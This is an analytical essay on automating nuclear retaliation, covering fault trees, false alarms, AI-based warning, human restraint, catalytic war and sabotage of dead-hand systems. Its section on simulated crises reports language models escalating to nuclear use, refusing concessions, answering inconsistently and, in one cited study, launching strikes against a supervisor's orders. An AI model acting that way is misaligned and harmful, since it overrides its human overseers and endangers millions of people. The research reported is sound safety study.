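When a failure is too rare for engineers to measure its frequency directly, they can estimate its probability from the events that would have to precede it. A fault tree maps these events by working backward from the disaster. Analysts multiply the probabilities of events that must all occur together, and can add the probabilities of alternative events when those events are rare.

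Barrett's RAND report contains three such trees for war between the United States and Russia. One begins with a false alarm in either side's warning system, another with the escalation of a conventional war near Russia, and the third with Russia's dead hand falsely indicating an attack. The trees are meant to show which events matter and how they combine, and they contain no probabilities.

In the dead-hand tree, a mistaken Russian launch needs all of the following:

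- Russian leaders believe they are in a crisis.
- Perimeter exists in working order, and they activate it.
- Something that looks like a nuclear explosion happens near Moscow, such as a meteoroid strike or a terrorist bomb.
- Communications with the leaders fail at about the same time, because of a cyberattack, crime or an accident.
- The operator lets the launch proceed.

Barrett illustrates this with a story in which terrorists explode nuclear weapons near Washington and then Moscow. The second blast cuts the bunker's links to headquarters but leaves it able to send a launch order. The official inside feels the explosion and sees that every condition is met. Nobody can tell him that Washington has been hit too, which would suggest that the United States was not the attacker. The tree shows the explosion and the broken links as separate branches, but in the story the same bomb causes both,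 so multiplying their probabilities would greatly understate the chance of the accident.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaders activate the system in one year out of 20, a false detection of an explosion coincides with lost contact in one activation out of 1,000, and the operator then launches half the time. A false launch would happen on average once in 40,000 years. If a machine that always launched replaced the operator, it would happen once in 20,000 years, which is still a tenth of the break-even rate of once in 2,000 years.

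This estimate depends on guesses, however. If the first two could each be ten times too high or too low, the rate of false activation with an operator could be anywhere from once in 400 years to once in 4 million years. A government could therefore calculate in good faith that its system passes the break-even test when it does not.

In Barrett's tree for warning systems, a minor alarm can lead to a decision about launching if officers haven't explained it by the deadline for saving the silo missiles. They have time to explain it in quiet periods but may not in a crisis. An automated launch-on-warning system would need a rule for alarms that remain unexplained at the deadline. A rule to launch would turn many of the harmless events of 1979 and 1980 into possible causes of war, while a rule to wait could mean losing the missiles.

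*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) tried to quantify the risk that false alarms would lead to a mistaken launch. It combined fault trees with Poisson processes, which model events that occur at random at some average rate. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, the risk may still be significant even if false alarms are rarer than they were during the Cold War and a mistaken launch could happen only during high tension. But public data on how often warning conferences occurred were limited, and the available US figures came mostly from a few Cold War years.

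### What artificial intelligence changes

Artificial intelligence can probably reduce false alarms from sensors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect broken instruments from unusual patterns in their readings. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss.

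These tools might have identified the false alarms caused by a falling rocket body in October 1979 and a faulty chip in June 1980. They can also be trained on real data, because satellites have observed many missile tests and space launches.

Judging whether a launch is part of an attack is much harder, because there are still no real attacks to train a system on. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a country preparing to strike first may look the same as one that fears a strike and is preparing to retaliate. A learned system could report that something unusual was happening, but it could not learn from its training data which unusual events come before a nuclear attack.

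The data may also reflect the fears of the government that collects it, and combining more sources does not correct an error that most of them share. In the early 1980s the KGB ran a computer program called VRYAN, which was supposed to tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fit what the leaders already believed, and the program's assessments then strengthened those beliefs.

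Unfamiliar inputs can cause ordinary software to fail too. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line, a predictable event on a flight that was not under attack. In a nuclear war, a computer would receive far stranger inputs, including partial messages and readings from damaged sensors. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program follows its specification, but such a proof does not show that the specification covers everything that might happen.

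Errors in a learned system may also be harder to recognize. The false attack in June 1980 looked random and differed from one command post to the next. A learned system that misinterpreted sensor data could instead report a detailed, believable attack and send the same picture to everyone. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the officers had been looking at a sophisticated algorithm's assessment. Calling NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the algorithm had reached its conclusion.

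Designers can reduce this problem by displaying what the sensors measured. In 1983, Petrov's screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had detected only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a plainer report would make people less likely to defer to the machine, though they would need a little more time to interpret it. This helps only if a person is reading the screen, because in a fully automated system the machine's interpretation triggers the launch directly.

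Automation could raise or lower the overall risk of false activation. If better filtering cut false alarms to a tenth but a government then let the machine launch by itself, each remaining false alarm would be far more dangerous.

### Lowther's reply

Lowther answers such doubts by arguing that people also make mistakes, yet nobody demands that they be perfect. Lowther also argues that layers of safeguards could contain a machine's errors as they have contained human ones.

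The statistics support him on the double standard. The United States has operated missile warning systems since about the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union began its main early-warning radar program late in that decade. Neither has launched by mistake. But even the longer American record, some 65 years, rules out only mistaken-launch rates higher than about once in 20 years, so nobody has shown that the human system meets the break-even standard either. People also performed unevenly in 1980. When the faulty chip produced another false warning on June 6, Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft, even though it knew by then that the equipment was unreliable. It kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference call ended. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop does not guarantee anything.

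But the historical evidence for layers comes from a system in which some of the layers were people. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the electronics had produced false information and "the human part correctly evaluated it." They also stressed that only trained personnel could order any action in response to a warning. The 147 possible threats that officers evaluated in those eighteen months are evidence that people and electronics work reasonably well together, but they don't show how a machine would perform alone.

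Machine layers would also have to reject almost all false alarms. Suppose a warning system faces 100 potentially threatening events a year, roughly the American rate around 1980. Four independent layers that each stop 90 percent of false alarms would let through one in 10,000, or one false activation per century. To reduce that to one in 2,000 years, the layers together could let through only one in 200,000. Adding more layers might not achieve this if they all relied on the same sensors or training data.

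A government could partly test such a system by connecting it to live warning data, but not to any weapons, and recording each time it would have launched. This might expose a bad system within months. Confidence in a system would gradually grow if it made no errors, but even decades of success would not prove it reliable enough. Lowther could avoid much of this difficulty by having a person make the final decision, but retaliation would then again depend on someone being alive, reachable and willing to order it.

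## What is lost when no one can stop the launch

Advocates of automated retaliation want it to work even if nobody is alive, reachable and willing to order a launch. But a person who can refuse is sometimes useful. An officer may doubt a false alarm, and a leader may hold back to keep a real war small. Someone must also be accountable for a decision that could kill millions of people.

### An officer who doubts the alarm

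Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet satellite early-warning bunker south of Moscow when a siren went off shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983. Forden, Podvig and Postol write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that tension with the West was high at the time. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile and rated the report highly reliable. Four more reports followed. Petrov's team began to panic, Korducki writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). Petrov didn't know whether the missiles were real, but he called his commanders and reported a false alarm.

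Stanislav Petrov's training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

Petrov could not order or prevent a launch. The alert passed automatically to the air defense forces, the General Staff and finally the national leadership. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki. Chatham House thinks the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, but the Soviet system would still have waited for nuclear explosions. Petrov may therefore have prevented a dangerous step, but he probably did not prevent a war.

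Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits Stanislav Petrov's "basic human essence and character" for his decision in 1983 to treat a warning of a US missile attack as a false alarm. But his main reason could have been programmed as a rule to ignore any attack by only a few missiles. His distrust of the satellites would have been harder to program, because it came from experience of how patchy the warning system was.

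One case is also weak evidence about officers in general. Even if only one officer in twenty would have rejected the alarm, there was a 5 percent chance that such an officer would be on duty.

Evidence of automation bias, however, suggests that a person who can stop a launch might not do so. In 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the crew accepted the classification and shot the jet down, although they had the authority to hold fire.

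Petrov doubted his computer partly because it was unreliable, so a better computer might get less scrutiny. Suppose a system gives a convincing false alarm once in 10 years and officers reject 95 percent of them. They then accept a false alarm once in 200 years. If an improved system gives a false alarm once in 50 years, but officers trust it so much that they reject only half, they accept one every 100 years, twice as often as before. Removing the officers would double the rate again, to once in 50 years, so even officers who trust the computer too much reduce the risk.

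### A leader who can keep a war small

People may also need to stop a machine that has detected a real explosion. Suppose a nuclear weapon destroys a remote air base and kills 2,000 people. The rival government says one of its crews fired by mistake. The machine follows a preset rule to launch 200 warheads after any nuclear explosion on home territory, and the rival's surviving submarines then destroy the defender's cities.

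Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state never meant to commit the act, from inadvertent escalation, in which it meant to act but did not know it was crossing the other side's red line. Sensors at a base that was hit would register the same explosion whether the attack was accidental, inadvertent, or the start of a deliberate war. A leader could telephone the rival, look at what its other forces were doing, and wait before deciding whether to retaliate.

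The following numbers are invented, with 100 points standing for the destruction of the country.

| Outcome | Defender's loss |
|---|---|
| The explosion was an accident and the leader does not retaliate | 2 |
| The attack was deliberate, but the war ends after a limited exchange | 10 |
| All-out war | 100 |

If the attack was deliberate and the leader has an 80 percent chance of ending the war early, the expected loss is 28 points. If an accident is as likely as a deliberate attack, the leader's overall expected loss is 15 points. The preset rule loses about 100 in both cases. Nobody knows whether a nuclear war can be kept limited, so 80 percent may be far too high, but even at 10 percent the leader's overall expected loss is about 47.

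The case for trying to stop a nuclear war early comes largely from Thomas Schelling, who argued in *Arms and Influence* that the power to hurt is most useful while it is held in reserve. After a limited exchange, each side may have lost a tenth of what it values, and has a strong reason to stop if stopping will save the rest. A machine that fires everything at once uses up the threat that could have ended the war. If the machine keeps firing through a ceasefire, the enemy gains nothing by agreeing to one. Ending a war also requires someone on each side who can make an offer and get the forces to obey it.

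O'Brien lists what a decision-maker needs to control escalation, including intelligence about the enemy, reports from the country's own forces and an estimate of civilian deaths. Much of this information would be missing or false. Herman Kahn compared leaders in this position to navigators using "dead reckoning", who work out where they are from their last known position, speed and direction. But an unsure leader can still delay the decision or ask the enemy a question, while a fixed rule allows only the responses its designers chose.

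### Two automated systems facing each other

A designer could program the machine to launch one warhead for each that lands. This would be much better than launching 200 in reply to one, but it would work poorly if the other side had a similar machine.

Suppose country A's system activates falsely and fires eight warheads at country B. Real warheads have exploded on B's territory, so every check in B's system correctly confirms an attack. If each system replies with half as many warheads as it received, the volleys are eight, four, two and one, and the exchange ends after 15 warheads. If each replies with the same number, they keep exchanging volleys of eight until one side runs out of weapons or its system stops working. If each replies with twice as many, the first five volleys total 248 warheads. A system that replies with fewer warheads than it receives is the safest, but a government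 that wants to frighten an attacker will be tempted to promise more.

If country A's retaliatory system misfired and launched missiles at country B, A's leaders might know within minutes. An intercontinental missile takes half an hour to arrive, so they could warn B, though B's leaders might suspect a trick. If B's system is fully automatic, B's leaders could not stop it from retaliating even if they believed the warning.

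If countries A and B each have an automated system that activates falsely once in 2,000 years, a false activation would start a war between them about once in 1,000 years. If B instead relied on leaders who would hold back half the time after a mistaken strike by A, an exchange would happen only once in 4,000 years. Each country's safety therefore depends on the other's software as well as its own. A could fit its missiles with a way to disarm them in flight, but an enemy might learn to use it.

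### Killing after deterrence has failed

The moral objection to retaliation is that it would kill millions of people, most of whom had no part in the attack, after the threat of retaliation had failed to prevent it.

Defenders of deterrence reply that the threat saves more lives than it risks. Suppose an attack would kill 50 million people and full retaliation would kill another 50 million. A false activation would then kill 100 million, because the country struck by mistake would retaliate in full. These figures are hypothetical.

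| Policy | Yearly chance of attack | Chance of retaliation | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 1% | 0% | 500,000 |
| Threat that people would carry out half the time | 0.1% | 50% | 75,000 |
| Automated threat that never misfires | 0.05% | 100% | 50,000 |
| Automated threat that misfires once in 2,000 years | 0.05% | 100% | 100,000 |

On these figures, the reply justifies keeping the threat rather than giving it up, but not necessarily automating it. The automated system saves lives compared with human control only if it misfires less than once in 4,000 years. People can also make the threat and then decide not to carry it out, which is one reason fewer people die under human control when deterrence fails.

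Someone who believes that killing innocent people is wrong whatever the consequences will not accept this arithmetic, with or without a machine.

O’Brien objects on grounds of accountability. He cites a 1970s IBM training document that said "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision.

Accountability would matter mainly before the launch, because an all-out war might leave no court or electorate to hold anyone accountable. A person who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to check the evidence. After a mistaken or limited launch, survivors would want to know who was responsible. The president could say that the rule was meant for a different kind of attack, the engineers that they followed the specification, and the officer who switched the machine on that the president had ordered it. A law could make the president responsible for whatever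 the machine did. That would address part of O'Brien's objection, but the president would still be answering for a launch ordered without knowledge of the facts.

### Restraint as a weakness

The strongest answer to these objections is that an attacker can exploit the restraint critics value. An attacker has more reason to think it can strike and survive if officers doubt warnings, leaders try to keep wars small, and commanders are reluctant to kill millions.

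The argument for removing human restraint is weak when that restraint comes from doubt about a warning. An attacker who knew Petrov's rule, that a real first strike would involve more than a few missiles, could fire five at Moscow and hope that the duty officer dismissed them. But the doubt would end when the missiles exploded, and by waiting the victim would lose only the weapons and leaders that could not survive until then.

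Moral reluctance to retaliate after a massive attack does little to weaken deterrence, because even a small chance of retaliation would deter most attackers.

The argument for automated retaliation is much stronger for limited attacks. Suppose an attacker gains 10 points by destroying a remote base if the victim doesn't respond, but loses a net 15 if the victim makes a limited reply. The threat deters the attack only if the chance of that reply is at least 40 percent. If the attacker would instead lose a net 100 points from a massive automatic reply, a chance of about 9 percent is enough. An automated system could therefore prevent small attacks that a leader's caution might invite.

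Automated retaliation cannot deter accidents. Even if the preset rule in the remote base example deterred every deliberate strike, it would still turn each accidental explosion into an all-out war. On the earlier numbers, the rule would do more harm than good if accidents made up more than about 22 percent of the explosions that would happen without it. To justify the rule, a government would have to be fairly sure that almost any nuclear explosion on its territory was intentional, and no country has any experience on which to base that estimate.

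### How restrained people are

Critics of automation can also expect too much of people. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could cause a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information and amplifying weaknesses in their judgment, even while people nominally remain in charge.

One such weakness is psychic numbing, the dulling of feeling as the number of victims grows. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Of the respondents told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the war, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million.

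When respondents then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for using either rose to 40 percent because killing 100,000 people looked moderate next to killing 2 million. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports this research, also reports that people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as expected American troop deaths rose.

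The respondents were members of the public, and no nuclear weapon had hit the United States in the scenario. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that the prospect of mass death would reliably stop a president. But choosing responses in advance would not necessarily be wiser, because the respondents showed this numbing even with clear casualty figures and no time pressure. A president approving a list of responses would also be comparing large strikes with larger ones. Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their worst impulses, which would require giving more people the ability to object to a launch rather than removing everyone who could.

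### Language models in simulated crises

If people judge so poorly, an AI system that weighed the options itself might seem better than a president or a fixed rule. Several researchers have given language models nuclear decisions to make, and how often the models chose nuclear weapons depended heavily on the set-up.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 crisis games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear step, such as a threat or a strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

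Models chose to use nuclear weapons much less often when they were asked single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 9,514 multiple-choice questions, five times each. On the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but chose either to threaten or to use them in 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model.

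*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made launching as tempting as possible for nine language models by having them advise a country whose leaders expected to win and whose opponent could not retaliate. Five of the models launched in most runs under every condition. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a country that was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese.

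The inconsistency is at least as worrying as the aggression in a machine that controls retaliation. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Time pressure may matter too. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change, but a system built for attacks that leave little time to decide would always face a deadline.

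Users can reduce some of this aggression with instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day war game in which one small model played eight countries. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They tested only one model, and the game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Instructions may also fail. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

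None of these studies tested a fixed-rule system or compared the models with human leaders facing the same choices. A rule such as "launch after an explosion and thirty minutes of silence" produces the same result in any language and on every run, so the findings about inconsistency do not apply to it. They are more relevant to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, although that system could choose only among responses a president had approved.

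One part of Payne's design resembles a false activation. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew this was an accident. Two of the three full-scale nuclear wars began with such an accident, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser but still extreme step. Payne set the accident rate, so the result is not evidence of how often real systems would fail, but it illustrates how an error can turn a crisis into an all-out war when the other side sees only the launch.

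A model's answers can be consistent without being restrained. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

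## Third parties and adversaries who exploit the system

If an automated system can fire by mistake, somebody may try to cause the mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government or group could exploit such a system to start a nuclear war between its enemies. The owner's main adversary could also disable the system and then strike first.

### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. According to *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018), American strategists took the danger seriously in the 1950s and usually had China in mind as the third party.

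Herman Kahn's essay "The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards", in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), described two kinds of country that might try to provoke a war between other powers. One is an ambitious country that might want the two strongest powers to destroy each other so that it could move up two places among world powers. The other, which Kahn thought much more likely, is a desperate country that might think only a bigger war could save it. For example, he imagined India losing a war to China and trying to provoke an American attack on China and Russia.

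Kahn still ranked catalytic war last among five ways a nuclear war could start, partly because of the enormous risk to the instigator. His main reason was that he expected both superpowers to adopt slow-reacting systems "with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war. Automated retaliation removes many of those stops, which weakens that reason.

Someone trying to set off an automated retaliation system can wait for a crisis, when the system is on and the evidence is most confusing, whereas a faulty chip fails at a random moment. Estimates of how often a system would fire by chance therefore understate the danger if somebody is trying to set it off. In War on the Rocks, James Johnson groups catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a war between two other states, with accidental and inadvertent escalation as "unintentional". That label fits the two states that end up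 fighting but not the third party, which intends the war.

An ally that joins a war because of a treaty is also in a different position, since it knows who the enemy is and chooses to keep its promise. Kahn was willing to extend the term "catalytic war" to any war in which one country embroils larger ones, which would include the First World War. But that broader meaning leaves out deception, and the new problem automated retaliation creates is that an adversary or third party could deceive a machine.

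The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in yet another sense. In *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More*, Shaw describes Narang's "catalytic" posture as a nuclear strategy meant to bring a superpower to a state's aid. Narang expects states to choose it when they have a reliable patron. South Africa, Israel and Pakistan all started with this posture, according to Arms Control Wonk (2015). Such a state wants its patron's protection and has no need to trick two other countries into fighting.

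### What an instigator needs

To start a catalytic war, a third party needs a motive, a way to make it look as if another country has attacked, and a victim that retaliates before learning the truth.

Automation does not create the motive. A country that wants its rivals destroyed wants this whether people or machines control their missiles.

How automation affects the deception depends on what triggers a launch. If the system waits for a nuclear explosion, the instigator still needs a nuclear weapon, which is very hard to get. Hayes cites a survey that documented 80 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1961 and 2016. Of these, 32 posed a substantial threat, and insiders took part in 44 percent of those 32. Yet no terrorist group is known to have obtained a working bomb. A system that launches on warning is easier to exploit because false data might be enough to trigger it.

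Automation most affects how soon the victim retaliates. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He argued that mischief is dangerous mainly when each side believes it must strike quickly. A government that loses nothing by striking an hour later can wait for better evidence. But once a fully automated system is on, mischief can cause a war without any further decision. A thirty-minute deadline in the software also creates urgency, even if the country's submarines could have waited weeks to retaliate.

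### A bomb of unknown origin

Suppose countries A and B are nuclear rivals in a tense dispute, and country C is losing a war to B. A has a dead hand that launches 50 warheads at B if it detects a nuclear explosion on A's territory and then receives no message from A's leaders for thirty minutes. C secretly sets off one nuclear weapon in A's capital.

The sensors correctly detect an explosion, and the leaders really are dead. The only error is the designers' assumption that any such attack must come from B. After thirty minutes the system launches against B, B's surviving forces retaliate against A, and C is rid of its enemy.

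Now suppose A has no automated system, and its surviving officials take a day to establish who was responsible. They can watch B's forces, question its leaders, ask other governments what their satellites saw and start examining the debris. They begin 80 percent sure that B did it. If B had started a nuclear war, it would probably have followed up, so suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that it would not attack again that day. If C was responsible, there is a 95 percent chance that B would not attack that day. If the day passes without an attack from B, the probability that B was responsible falls to about 30 percent by Bayes' rule.

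The officials might still not know that C was responsible, but they would have good reason not to destroy B. If B really did attack, however, it could use the day of waiting to destroy A's silo missiles, which matters most if A has no submarines at sea.

People can blame the wrong country too. Schelling discusses Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in which Egypt bombs Washington and the Americans, who have only minutes to decide, retaliate against Russia. Having a day to decide helps only if the people in charge are willing to use it.

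The automated system also endangers B, which knows that it is innocent. If A has published its launch rule to make the threat believable, B also knows that 50 warheads will launch in half an hour and that it has no way to convince the machine of its innocence. B might attack A's missiles and transmitters immediately, in the hope that only 20 warheads get through. Kahn saw a similar danger without automation. He wrote that if an American submarine accidentally fired on the United States, the Soviet Union might see the explosions and decide it was too dangerous to wait for the Americans to work out what had happened.

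Requiring proof of the attacker's identity would reward an attacker who hid it, so A's designers might instead aim the system at every nuclear rival. This would discourage C, which would also be a target, but it would kill even more innocent people. Kahn's Doomsday Machine is the extreme case, because an ambitious country that triggered it would destroy itself too.

An instigator can also exploit plans that treat several countries as one enemy. In one of Kahn's examples, China tells Russia that it will attack the United States the next day, and that Russia may as well join in because the Americans will strike it anyway. This works only if Russia believes the Americans would not distinguish between the two. An automated system with both countries on its target list would give Russia good reason to believe that.

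### Johnson's case that the danger is growing

In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) acknowledges that many specialists have considered catalytic nuclear war unworkable, but argues that AI is making it more plausible because a third party may no longer need a nuclear weapon. It could instead corrupt the information that nuclear-armed states rely on.

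Johnson's Modern War Institute summary of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, identifies three developments that make nuclear crises harder to manage. Officials receive more information than they can check, governments are automating more of their command systems, and false information is becoming cheaper to produce and harder to recognize. Because it is also hard to establish who carried out a cyberattack, an instigator could target two rivals at once and lead each to blame the other, which Johnson calls a "double-sided catalytic attack". Less sophisticated groups probably can't carry out such operations yet, but he expects AI to make them easier.

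In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defense minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defense ministry said the report was false, and the exchange did not escalate. The case shows that a crude fake can provoke a nuclear threat from a senior official, and that a correction can easily end the matter when neither side is rushed to act.

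In most of Johnson's scenarios, people believe a lie, so not all of them count against automated retaliation. A fake video might enrage a president, but it cannot produce the ground shock, light and pressure that Perimeter's sensors measure. A simple dead hand system that launches only after detecting explosions could be harder to fool than a frightened government. But the video could still persuade leaders to switch the system on, or to launch without it.

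His argument applies more directly to the system Lowther and McGiffin propose. That system would have to combine data from many sources to assess an attack within minutes, and an outsider might be able to corrupt some of them. A person could believe the same false data, but might also telephone the other side before acting.

Johnson wants governments to harden their systems against cyberattack, add redundant safeguards and stronger authentication of launch orders, and train staff to contain errors. He notes that a government could also deny a false report through diplomatic channels before its rival acted on it. This would work only if a person on the rival's side could call off the launch.

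### The risk to the instigator

No catalytic nuclear war has occurred. Hayes writes that the American fear of one faded in the 1960s because both superpowers could inflict overwhelming damage on any small country that tried to set them against each other. He considers a catalytic strike by a nuclear-armed state "highly irrational" when others could retaliate against it. He argues that a terrorist group would almost certainly be found and destroyed unless its attack annihilated the government that would hunt it down.

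That exception matters more if the victim has a dead hand, because a war started by that system could destroy the investigators. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this might change an instigator's calculation. In the example, starting the war and escaping punishment are independent.

| | People decide | A machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plot starts a war | 5% | 90% |
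| Chance that someone punishes the instigator | 80% | 50% |
| Expected result for an ambitious state | −79 | −32 |
| Expected result for a desperate state | −99 | −55 |

The ambitious state gains 20 points if its rivals fight and loses 100 if someone punishes it. It does better to do nothing, which brings 0, even when the victim's retaliation is automated, and this supports the skeptics. The desperate state loses nothing if the war starts and nobody punishes it, and loses 100 otherwise. If it expects to lose 90 points in its present war, the plot is worthwhile only if retaliation is automated. Automation therefore matters most for the desperate state, which Kahn thought the more likely instigator.

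The absence of catalytic war so far is weak evidence about the danger in a world with fully automated systems, because for decades any instigator faced governments whose leaders could stop to ask who was responsible. Even Perimeter probably kept a crew involved in the decision.

Hayes thinks a terrorist attack is more likely to act as a "trigger" for states that are already close to nuclear war. Each state would loosen its nuclear controls in response to the attack and to the other's precautions, whether or not the terrorists intended it. If leaders switched on automated systems as one of those precautions, the escalation would be harder to stop.

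### The main adversary

The state that a dead hand is meant to deter does not want to set it off, but still has strong reasons to feed it false data. The false sensor data that O'Brien warned about might be meant "only to provide local freedom of action", for example by hiding the movement of troops or ships. If that data reached an automated retaliation system, a deception meant to help a small conventional operation could contribute to a nuclear launch that neither side wanted.

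An adversary planning a first strike would want the system not to retaliate. Suppose a state relies entirely on a machine with a 90 percent chance of retaliating, and the attacker has the same payoffs as in the two-move game, where a 9 percent chance is enough to deter. If the attacker secretly sabotages the machine and is 95 percent sure it succeeded, it puts the chance of retaliation at only 4.5 percent, which is low enough for a strike to look worthwhile. The owner still believes the chance is 90 percent, so it has no reason to strengthen its forces or offer concessions.

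The attacker, however, cannot fully test the interference without risking discovery, and the owner may repair or replace the software without noticing anything wrong. In this example, the attacker has to be about 90 percent sure of success before a strike makes sense. If it would lose 1,000 points from retaliation instead of 100, it has to be about 99 percent sure. Few governments should have that much confidence in a secret operation against a system they cannot inspect, though leaders sometimes believe optimistic advisers.

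This kind of sabotage is much less useful against a state that keeps people as a backup than against one that replaces them with a machine. If a surviving commander has an independent 30 percent chance of ordering retaliation, an attacker who is 95 percent sure of having disabled the machine still faces a 33.5 percent chance of retaliation. An attacker can use one flaw to disable every copy of a program, but has to kill or isolate each authorized commander.

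A state that discovered interference with its retaliation system during a crisis might also conclude that an attack was coming and launch while it still could.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AI could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for undermining it and could create new threats to command systems. Delegating decisions to AI might make them more rational, as the paper notes, but the weaker states most tempted to automate would probably have the fewest resources to protect their systems, and their opponents might well have better AI.

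### The price of being predictable

A dead hand deters because an enemy knows what will trigger it and believes that nothing will stop it. With the same knowledge, a third party can work out which events to imitate, and an attacker can work out which to avoid. People are harder to exploit this way because they can notice that something is odd and depart from the plan, but that also makes them less reliable as a threat.

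An adversary who finds inputs that a learned system consistently misjudges may be able to predict its behavior better than its owner can, even though nobody wrote down the system's criteria. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues wrote that training a system on deceptive examples reduced this weakness somewhat, but that no known method eliminated it.

The owner could instead announce that the system exists but keep its exact rule secret. Suppose a system launches after five nuclear explosions, as in Kahn's thought experiment. An attacker who knows this can use four bombs without triggering it. If the number is secret and equally likely to be anything from one to ten, four bombs carry a 40 percent chance of retaliation, which is more than enough to deter in the earlier example. But a single bomb from a third party, which could not have triggered the original system, now has a 10 percent chance of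 starting a nuclear war.
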